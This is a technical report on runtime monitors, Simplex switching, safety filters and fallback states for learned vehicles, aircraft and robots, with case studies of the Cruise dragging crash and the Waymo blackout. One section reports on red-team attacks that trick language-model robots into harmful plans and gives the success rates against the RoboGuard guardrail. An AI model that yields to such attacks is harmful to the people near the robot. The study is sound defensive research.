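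Collins relied more on independent measurements of position. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a monitor that adds up satellite measurements of velocity to estimate the distance from the centreline. Small velocity errors accumulate (a constant sideways error of 0.05 m/s would reach 1.5 m after 30 s), so the system corrects the position with a conventional vision program that looks for the line in the image. If neither source is available, it adds up acceleration measurements instead. Another monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, and helps the system decide when the aircraft can resume after slowing or stopping.

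To test the monitors, Collins Aerospace deliberately trained the network badly. In one demonstration, it trained the network only on morning images and ran the simulation at 4 pm. In the other, it trained the network only on afternoon images and ran the simulation at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe both times. Collins presents the results as videos, and Cofer gives no success rate, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how often it does.

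Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor that is easier to verify than the learned component. They can on a runway, because the centreline has a fixed position that satellite navigation can check. The van can check its lane in the same way, but it can't check for pedestrians like this because they are not on any map.

Boeing has since tested automated taxiing with a real aircraft, a single-engine Cessna Caravan, at a NASA facility in California. Boeing (2025) reports that the pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls. Engineers sent the aircraft digital versions of air traffic control's instructions, and the team simulated the traffic of a busy airport. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, describes the tests as part of a project with EASA on the rules for safety-related AI. Boeing's report gives no error rates and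 mentions no runtime monitor. The pilots are supposed to watch the system constantly, as they do with an autopilot.

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm can work as specified and still come too late to be useful. One of the rules in the 2022 paper raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10° and doesn't fall to 8° or less within about 10 s. The wait prevents false alarms from brief errors that the controller would correct anyway. But at the paper's taxiing speed limit of 5 m/s, an aircraft with a constant heading error of 10° moves 5 × 10 × sin 10° ≈ 8.7 m sideways in 10 s, almost six times the distance Boeing allows.

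The van has much less time. Suppose a child comes into view 31 m ahead, the camera network fails to detect the child, and a monitor that compares the network's output with lidar flags a conflict in every frame. If the van brakes after three consecutive alarms, it has travelled 3 m and can stop in the remaining 28 m. If the engineers require five alarms to reduce unnecessary braking, 25 m remain, and the van hits the child at 3.9 m/s (14 km/h).

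Collins dealt with this by having its monitors predict where the aircraft would come to rest if it braked now. They slow or stop the aircraft before the predicted stopping point moves outside the safe part of the runway. The van's monitor can make the same calculation once lidar has measured the distance to the child, but not if the parked car hides the child from both sensors.

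## Overriding unsafe commands

An alarm alone doesn't slow a vehicle, so some guardrails replace or alter the learned model's commands before they reach the brakes and steering. Such a guardrail needs a limit that a computer can check, a safe alternative command, and a correct measurement of the surroundings.

### Switching to a verified backup

In runtime assurance, a simple, verified part supervises an unverified one and can take over from it. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit the idea to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of their co-authors. In the van, it would have four elements:

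1. The learned controller drives the van in normal operation.
2. The backup is simple enough for engineers to verify. Here, it stays in the lane and brakes at 6 m/s².
3. The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup can keep the van safe.
4. The switching rule hands control to the backup before the van leaves this set.

Suppose an obstacle stands still d metres ahead and the van is moving at speed v. The recoverable states are those in which

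d ≥ 0.5v + v² / 12.

The two terms are the reaction distance and the braking distance. At 15 m/s these are 7.5 m and 18.75 m, so the backup must act while the obstacle is still at least 26.25 m away.

The switching rule has to predict the van's state one step ahead, because the backup can no longer guarantee anything once the van has left the set. Suppose the rule runs every 0.1 s, the van is 28 m from the obstacle, and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². At the next step the van would be 26.5 m away and would need 26.9 m to stop, so the backup has to take over now. If the controller commanded a constant speed instead, the van would need only 26.25 m to stop, and the controller could keep control for another step.

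This check doesn't depend on how the learned controller chose its command, so engineers can verify the other three elements and leave the controller unverified. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, see compelling evidence that runtime assurance works well in aviation but doubt it transfers easily to learned functions. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from A, the strictest level, to E. If the whole function needs level A, so do the monitor, the switch and the backup, while the learned function needs at least level C. Developers may use a level below A for the learned function only if the monitor correctly detects all of its failures in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues think it is unclear whether anyone can show this for a neural network.

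They also warn against letting the monitor use data that the learned function's software has processed, because that software would then need level A as well. In the van, the emergency brake should read the lidar directly, not through the driving model's computer. The engineers also have to consider how often the backup will act, because passengers and other drivers may accept an emergency stop once a year but not on every trip.

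### Changing the command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole command, so the van can go from normal driving to full braking in a single step. A safety filter leaves safe commands alone and changes an unsafe one only as much as it must. A common way to build one uses a control barrier function, h(x). This is a function of the machine's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

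dh/dt ≥ −γ h(x),

where γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from the edge of the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in a safe state remains in one.

If the machine moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, and the learned model proposes u_L, the filter solves

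minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γ h(x).

The first expression measures the change to the command, and the second is the barrier condition for this machine. The condition is linear in u, so a computer can solve the problem many times a second.

For the van, the engineers can take h = d − 0.5v − v² / 12, the distance to spare. Its rate of change is −v − (0.5 + v/6)a, where a is the acceleration, so the condition becomes

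a ≤ (γh − v) / (0.5 + v/6).

The table shows the result at 15 m/s with γ = 1 per second when the model wants to accelerate at 1 m/s².

| Distance to the obstacle | Distance to spare, h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 23.75 m | +2.9 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 41.25 m | 15 m | 0 | 0 |
| 32.25 m | 6 m | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 26.25 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

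The van slows down gradually instead of braking at the last possible moment. A larger γ gives the model more freedom but leads to later and harder braking. With γ = 3, the van could still accelerate at 1 m/s² when it is 32.25 m away.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the equations. This calculation assumes that the brakes respond immediately and treats the half-second delay as extra distance, so a real design would have to model the delay. On a wet road, where the van brakes at only 4.5 m/s², the 12 in h must be changed to 9. Conditions can also conflict. If avoiding a child requires the van to brake at 5 m/s² and protecting a motorcyclist close behind requires it to brake at no more than 3 m/s², no command satisfies both, so the engineers need to decide beforehand which condition to relax.

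### Distance rules for traffic

Most obstacles in traffic move. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of rules for how much distance to keep from other road users. For a vehicle that follows another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the vehicle behind, ρ its response time, a the most it may accelerate during that time, and b_r the braking it is sure to achieve afterwards. The speed of the vehicle in front is v_f, and b_f is the hardest it could brake.

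Suppose the van follows a car, both at 15 m/s, and the car can brake at 8 m/s². With ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_r = 6 m/s², the van has to stay 7.5 + 0.25 + 21.3 − 14.1 ≈ 15 m behind. If the car were standing still, the distance would be 29.1 m. This is more than 26.25 m because the rule includes the van's possible acceleration during its response time.

Other rules cover sideways distances, cutting in, right of way and blocked views. For example, a van passing a parked car has to allow for a child behind that car whom no sensor can detect yet. If a child could step out 10 m ahead, the recoverable-set formula limits the van's speed to 8.4 m/s (30 km/h).

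If all road users obeyed the rules and measured their surroundings correctly, they would not collide. In practice, the result depends on what the engineers assume about other road users. If the car in front hits a wall and stops almost instantly, it decelerates much faster than the assumed 8 m/s². The van, 15 m behind, would then hit it at about 11.6 m/s (42 km/h) without having broken the rule. Always assuming the worst would prevent this, but the van would need such large gaps that other cars would keep moving into them.

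### When the measured distance is wrong

All of these methods use the distance to the obstacle, and they fail if that distance is wrong. Suppose the van's perception overstates distances by 5 m. When the measured distance is 26.25 m, the obstacle is really 21.25 m away. The van covers 7.5 m before the brakes take effect, which leaves 13.75 m for braking, so it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 13.75) ≈ 7.7 m/s (28 km/h), even though the rule was applied correctly.

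Understating the distance by 5 m would only make the van brake too early. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the two errors differently. It accepts underestimates as a loss of performance but requires a strict upper bound on overestimates, which engineers can add to the stopping distance. Its tests allowed an overestimate of 10 cm plus 5% of the true distance. At 26.25 m this comes to 1.4 m, and a van that did not add this to its stopping distance would hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

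A margin does not help if perception misses the obstacle altogether. Bansal and colleagues examined four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which public investigation reports existed, including the one in Tempe. In each, the system failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it.

### A lidar check with a geometric guarantee

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex idea to missed obstacles. A learned system drives the car, and a separate safety layer that uses no machine learning checks the lidar data for obstacles. The safety layer brakes if it finds an obstacle that the learned system has missed and that the car could hit within its stopping time.

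The safety layer can be simpler than ordinary perception because it only has to find how far away an obstacle is and which line on the road the car must not cross. It doesn't need to tell a pedestrian from a bicycle, and it can ignore anything completely hidden behind another obstacle.

A spinning lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams. For each direction, the program starts with the lowest beam, which has to hit the road, and works upwards. It calculates the slope between each point and the one below. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one point to the next, the program marks an obstacle.

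Bansal and colleagues worked out mathematically when this must succeed. If two neighbouring beams hit an upright surface, the slope between those points is 90°. Since the slope on the road was zero, it has to change by at least 45° at one of the two steps, which is well above the threshold. If only one beam hits, detection depends on how high up it does so. The result is a simple limit of the form

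height ≥ k × distance + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor. The program always detects an obstacle above this limit. For the main lidar in a public dataset of Waymo's, the minimum height was below 0.5 m everywhere within the sensor's 75 m range. No comparable formula exists for a neural network that finds pedestrians in images.

The guarantee has conditions, however. Every beam that hits something solid must produce a measurable reflection. This fails with very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces, and in rain, smoke or fog. The paper estimates that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With a range of 7.5 m, the van could drive at no more than 7 m/s. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 cm at 75 m. At least one beam must reach the road in front of the obstacle, so the main lidar can't cover the few metres closest to the van.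 The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that filter out noise and draw boundaries around objects.

From the guaranteed detection distance, the paper derives a speed below which the car always stops in time:

v_safe = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Here a is the braking deceleration, L the delay before braking, and D the detection distance minus a safety margin. With the van's values (6 m/s², 0.5 s and 26.25 m), the formula gives 15 m/s, as expected. The theorem applies to obstacles of at least a stated height that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a child who runs towards the van's path.

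Bansal and colleagues calculated a safe speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for their simulated car when obstacles are at least 0.75 m high. They assumed braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s. They measured up to 0.048 s for the safety layer's calculations, which would lower the limit by only about 0.3 m/s. A half-second delay like the van's would lower it to about 14.4 m/s.

They then ran about 2,400 simulations in which the car approached a stopped vehicle, at starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s and distances of 10 to 100 m. In a third of the runs, they deleted the stopped vehicle from the learned system's output. Below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer did as well as a car that braked fully from the start, though it still hit the vehicle when the run began too close for any car to stop. Above that speed, it collided more often than the car that braked immediately.

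The researchers also tested the detector on real lidar recordings from 16 clear-weather scenes in the Waymo dataset. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, the automatic evaluation counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the detector had found but split into two pieces, which left no missed obstacles.

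That is a good result, but the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves. Many of the 7,565 must also be the same object in successive frames, so they are not all independent tests. The van's failure budget requires the second layer to find 999 of every 1,000 people the learned detector misses, and this test didn't measure those cases separately.

The safety layer intervenes only when the learned system fails to detect an obstacle. If a deer jumps in front of the car undetected, the safety layer brakes. Once the learned system detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues defend this design by arguing that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and that the safety layer cannot determine which is better.

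### The dispute over learned outputs in the safety layer

A guard that brakes for everything near the car will often stop the car unnecessarily. It could avoid many of these stops by using information from the learned system, such as the position of the lane markings, but then its guarantee would depend on the component it is supposed to check.

According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), engineers can use conventional methods to assure guards that don't use machine learning, but these guards may intervene crudely. Guards with learned perception can act earlier and more gently, but nobody can yet assure them to the same standard. Where possible, Bloomfield and Rushby would change the task to avoid the need for learned perception. For example, conventional navigation can keep a drone inside a fixed block of airspace, and a shuttle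 bus on its own track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians as it would in mixed traffic.

The argument for a crude guard on ordinary roads is that only a few responses are useful at the last second, essentially braking or steering away, whatever caused the emergency. The argument against it is that better perception would recognise the danger sooner and make the emergency stop unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining the two approaches in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A learned driving system would do the normal work, a different learned system would correct most of its unsafe commands, and a conventional emergency brake would be the last resort. The middle layer would make emergency stops rarer, but the safety argument would depend on the brake. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a middle layer that checks only actions usually relies on the driving system's perception of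 the road, so it can't protect a pedestrian the driving system has missed.

Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use some learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues describe a car in which the safety layer receives the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. When the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator if it is in a neighbouring lane, and ignores it if it is further away. Instead of braking at once, the safety layer can also send the obstacle's position to the learned system and request a new plan. It then checks the new plan and brakes if that is unsafe too.

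Their proof permits outputs only from functions that neither feed into the obstacle detector nor depend on it. They consider lane detection one such function. The condition excludes preprocessing that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault there could make both the detector and the safety layer miss the same obstacle. Under this condition, a failure of the obstacle detector alone can't cause a collision.

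The guarantee for Perception Simplex assumed that sensors work and obstacles stand still. Synergistic Simplex also assumes that the lane estimate is correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that this added assumption doesn't make the car less safe, because a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway, just as it would be with broken brakes. But by their own formulas, Synergistic Simplex is less safe than Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection fail together. If each failure has a 50% chance of making the car act unsafely, and a lane error has a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer, the car acts unsafely in 75% of such cases without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex.

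How much this matters depends on how often the lane estimate and the obstacle detections fail together. In the simulated car, a single end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produced both. Low sun could cause errors in both at once, even though neither is calculated from the other. A lane error could then make a child appear to be in the neighbouring lane, and the safety layer would release the accelerator where Perception Simplex would have braked.

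In the experiments with a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the learned system alone and stopped safely in all ten with either design. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car never crashed, but the designs differed in how often it reached its destination.

| System | Runs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
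| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane estimates | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

These runs took place in clear daylight without other traffic. TransFuser++ can't accept new constraints while driving, so the researchers tested the replanning link separately, with a different planner in another simulator. In that test, the car got past an obstacle in its own lane and completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both links in one vehicle, and they did not test the disputed case, in which the lane estimate is wrong.

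### Overrides in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an automatic override that has been saving fighter pilots for more than a decade by preventing them from flying intact aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, and that such crashes account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

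Auto GCAS works much like the van's switching rule. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late to clear the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

Pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and they would turn off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system intervenes only after an attentive pilot would have pulled up. This keeps unnecessary interventions rare but leaves very little margin for errors in the map or the measured position. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override the system.

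The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. Both pages are undated, so the manufacturer's count may include a more recent case. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions in the F-16.

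Individual cases make the rescue counts credible. Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tested Auto GCAS, reports that a trainee lost consciousness under high acceleration and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months of its introduction. In the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force was only starting to install it, two other F-16 pilots died after becoming disoriented and hitting the sea or the ground. However, the counts don't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or too late.

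In all these cases Auto GCAS protected a human pilot. The same mechanism could supervise a learned model, since the check doesn't depend on who is flying. But like the monitors for the taxiing aircraft, it relies on a map, so it would not help the van avoid pedestrians.

Learned agents first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022 as part of a DARPA programme. In September 2023, an agent flew simulated close combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported 21 test flights over this period and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off but did not have to during the combat trials.

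The flights show that a team can test learned agents in a fast aircraft under close supervision, with trained pilots as the backup. They provide little evidence about the override, because nobody had to use it in combat and 21 flights are far too few to estimate how often rare failures occur.

### Automatic emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking has been studied on a much larger scale. The US Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which pools data from carmakers and the government, reported in 2025 that cars with the system had 46% fewer front-to-rear crashes than comparable cars without it for model years 2015 to 2017, and 52% fewer for 2021 to 2023.

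The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and less certain. The same study found a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but no difference at night on roads without street lighting. All these figures compare cars with and without the system, so differences between the drivers may explain part of the effect.

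The main drawback of automatic emergency braking is false braking. In 2022, US regulators opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of sudden braking for no apparent reason. That is about one complaint per 6,000 cars, but most drivers who experience such braking probably never report it. A US rule adopted in 2024 therefore requires tests for unnecessary braking as well as for missed obstacles. For example, cars must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. The rule makes emergency braking standard on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029, according to Bloomfield and Rushby.

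Like Auto GCAS, these systems backed up humans, and they mostly had to act when a driver was distracted or reacted too slowly. A learned driving model doesn't get distracted, but it may fail to recognise a person in plain view. The halved crash rate therefore doesn't predict how often such a brake would work when the van's model misses a pedestrian. If the brake uses its own camera-based neural network to find pedestrians, it may also share some of the driving model's flaws.

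Emergency braking also covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and forward collisions make up only part of these. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing against side collisions at junctions. Robotaxis in San Francisco have obstructed emergency crews dozens of times without hitting anything, and braking would not have helped in those cases.

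### Checking the plans of language-model robots

Some robots use a large language model to turn a spoken or written request into a plan, such as driving to a room and inspecting an object. A distance rule can keep such a robot from bumping into people, but it can't detect a plan that would cause harm without a collision, such as blocking an emergency exit.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a guardrail called RoboGuard for this purpose. It checks each plan in two stages:

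1. A separate language model receives general rules, such as not harming anyone, and the robot's current map of rooms, people and objects. It turns them into precise constraints, for example that the robot must never enter a certain area. Users can't send messages to this model, so they can't talk it out of a rule.
2. A conventional program compares the plan with the constraints. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out. If not, the program replaces it with one that does.

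The program provably never sends the robot a plan that breaks the constraints, but the constraints come from a language model and are not guaranteed to be correct. This puts RoboGuard between the two kinds of guard that Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish.

Tests of RoboGuard mainly used deliberate attempts to make the robot do harm, in simulated offices and outdoor areas. Under the most effective standard attack, the unguarded robot accepted harmful plans in 92.3% of attempts, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When the attacker could also see the guardrail's internal state and the robot's map, the rate was 5.2%. The robot still completed all ten harmless tasks. In a trial with a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful plans, though with so few attempts the true failure rate could be as high as 8%.

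The failures came from the language model's constraints. Sometimes the model didn't recognise that an everyday object could be dangerous, or it overlooked a condition about the order of events. In one set of tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of harmful plans from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when the researchers also made its answers more random.

These percentages do not describe ordinary operation. When the researchers asked for harmful actions directly, without trying to trick the robot, it complied in only 1.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 0.2% with it. They did not measure how often RoboGuard catches accidental errors, such as a plan based on a misunderstood request.

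RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one demonstration, the robot was told to find a person and run into them. RoboGuard let it explore while the map contained nobody, then blocked the approach once the robot had detected a person and added them to the map. If the robot had not detected the person, RoboGuard would have had no constraint to enforce. Ravichandran and colleagues add that their constraints may not be suitable when the robot's physical movement is critical to safety, so a robot that works near people would also need a limit on speed or distance. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar division for machines that use large models. The model would help to interpret the scene and draft plans but would not control the machine directly, and a Simplex layer with a verified controller would sit underneath.

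## Choosing what the machine does when it cannot continue

An emergency brake can stop the delivery van in the middle of a street, but the van can't stay there for long. Engineers therefore have to choose a minimal risk condition, the state a machine should reach when it cannot continue its task. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name overstates how safe this state is. In SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary, the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so another state may be safer.

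### Rating the states the van can reach

The engineers first list the states the van can reach from normal driving. It can stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb, drive on slowly to a car park or return to the depot. They then estimate the risk of each state, including the risk of getting there, for different streets and failures.

Suppose one of the van's front cameras fails on a quiet street. If the van stops in the lane, the risk of a serious collision is one in a million per minute. At the kerb the risk is one in ten million per minute, but pulling over with a camera missing adds a one-off risk of one in 100,000. If a recovery crew arrives after 5 minutes, the total risk is 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the lane and 10⁻⁵ + 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ at the kerb, so the van should stay in the lane. If the crew takes 20 minutes, the totals are 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the van should pull over. The two options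 are equally risky at about 11 minutes.

The situation can matter much more than the waiting time. If the van has just hit something and there is a 1% chance that a person is lying underneath, any movement carries about a 1% risk of injuring them, so the van has to stay where it is.

The engineers also check that the van can still reach each state after the failure. To pull over, it needs working steering, a free space and a view of any cyclist coming up on the kerb side. Even an emergency stop depends on what the sensors recorded before they failed. If the van loses all its sensors at 15 m/s, it takes 0.5 + 15 / 6 = 3 s to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 4.2 m in that time, so anyone that close to the van's path could step into it undetected.

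Lack of power can also rule out a state. If the main battery fails and a reserve can run the computers and steering for only 30 s, the van can't reach a parking bay 200 m ahead at 5 m/s, because the drive takes 40 s. Waiting also uses energy. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours.

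### Machines that cannot simply stop

Fenn and colleagues discuss an aviation design in which a monitor can disconnect a function when its output is wrong. They point out that this makes sense only if losing the function matters less than a wrong output. That is true of the van, which can stand still without its driving model. An aircraft may have to fly for hours before it can land, so it needs a backup that can continue the task. Conventionally, the main function detects its own failure and alerts the backup. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that learned perception can do this, so a separate monitor may have to do it instead.

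A walking robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. If a rigid pole 1.7 m tall topples over, its tip hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s (25 km/h). A robot with limp joints would crumple instead, but it could still injure someone beside it. It is safer for the robot to stop walking, crouch and then cut the power, but the motors, balance sensors and controller must keep working for the few seconds this takes.

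ISO 25785-1 is a planned standard for such robots. NVIDIA reported in June 2026 that it was contributing to the standard, which suggests the text was still unfinished.

Stopping a factory robot halfway through a movement can be dangerous even if it is bolted to the floor and can't fall over, for instance if it is holding a heavy part above a workbench. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define approved exit states for each action. To test these states, engineers pick random moments to withdraw the robot's permission to act, then compare its behaviour with the plan. They should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

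### Stop, pull over, carry on or hand over

Each option for the van has a different weakness.

| Option | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Quick, and needs little more than brakes | Blocks traffic and emergency vehicles, and others may hit the van |
| Pull over | Clears the lane | Needs steering, side vision and a free space |
| Continue with reduced ability | Gets the van out of a junction or tunnel | Exposes people to a weakened machine for longer |
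| Hand over to someone on board | A person can judge unfamiliar situations | The person may not be paying attention |
| Ask a remote assistant | One person can help many vehicles | Needs a data connection and an assistant who is free |

If the van continues, it has to slow down to match its remaining capabilities. Suppose dirt on a sensor cuts the distance at which it reliably detects people to 15 m. Setting the stopping distance, 0.5v + v² / 12, equal to 15 m gives a maximum speed of 10.7 m/s (39 km/h).

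Pulling over doesn't remove all the danger either, especially on a motorway. A driverless truck has nobody to set out warning triangles behind it. US regulators have therefore let operators use warning beacons on the cab when one of these trucks stops on the shoulder, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

The options can also follow one another. The van might drive slowly out of a junction, pull over and then contact a remote assistant.

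### Why a handover needs a time limit

People need time to react even when they are already driving. In an accident analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's regulators, the engineering consultancy Exponent drew on driver studies for typical reaction times of 1.1 to 1.6 s to an expected hazard and 2 to 3 s to an unexpected one at night. In 2 to 3 s the van travels 30 to 45 m, which is more than its stopping distance. A handover would therefore come too late to avoid hitting a child who steps out 26 m ahead.

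Someone who is only supervising, like the operator in Tempe, may need longer because they must first look up, understand the situation and take hold of the controls.

Handover makes more sense when the problem is still some distance away. Suppose the van has a supervisor on board and detects roadworks 300 m ahead that it can't handle and will reach in 20 s. If pulling over takes 9 s, the van must start doing so by itself unless the supervisor takes over within 11 s. Without this limit, it could reach the roadworks while still waiting for the supervisor.

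The engineers also need to know how many supervisors exceed the limit, which an average takeover time doesn't show. If one supervisor in 50 takes longer than 11 s, the van will have to pull over by itself in 2% of handovers, and it must be able to do so safely.

A remote assistant may be able to do less than a person on board. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo's cars automatically contact a remote team for advice when it is unclear how to proceed, but the remote operator does not take control. The car must therefore be able to wait safely.

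### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan and a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman crossing against the pedestrian signal passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 s later at 30 km/h.

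Exponent's own figures cast doubt on its statement that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the Cruise car had reacted to the first. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 s before the impact, when the woman landed in the lane, would have prevented any contact. If the car had begun an emergency stop when the Nissan hit her, with the van's delay and brakes, it would have stopped in about 9 m. It travelled about 23 m before it reached her. The car's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

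The Cruise car came to a stop 1.8 s after hitting the woman, with her underneath. It started moving again about 0.05 s later.

The software chose its response partly based on where on the car the impact had occurred. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, while a side impact led to the less drastic response of stopping in the outermost lane. The software located the impact from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before the impact, the lidars could detect little of the woman except a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car.

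The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the response to a side impact should have kept it where it was. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software did not treat the car's position as a valid place to stop. The car drove on for about 6 m at up to 12 km/h and dragged the woman along the road. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

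The car stopped 8.8 s after the impact, and only because another check found that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 m.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so the failure was a functional insufficiency. To avoid dragging the woman, the software needed her correct position. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have prevented the dragging, since the collision software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. Any fallback that moves the machine has the same weakness, because it relies on the machine's own perception of its surroundings, and an error in that perception may be what caused the emergency.

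Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within 5 s of the impact, when it was already pulling over. If it had stayed stopped for another 3 s or so, they would have connected before it moved, although they would have needed more time to understand the situation. Koopman thinks a car should wait for remote assistance after a collision and not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath. He suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking streets may have influenced Cruise's decision to clear the lane so quickly.

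Having a remote assistant doesn't guarantee a good response. Koopman found no indication that Cruise's staff called the emergency services, although they had seen the collision. A bystander called them. The remote team also described the accident as a minor collision, and Cruise did not raise it to the most serious category until two hours after the impact.

These details come from an investigation that Cruise commissioned, and the published version of Exponent's analysis has many passages blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents the company as favourably as possible. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

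### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars then waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion.

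Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times in the affected area, according to company data that The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. The company said that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 pm, an average of about two stoppages per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in its summary of the hearing that over 1,500 cars stalled, but it probably counted stoppages as cars. Waymo said at the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

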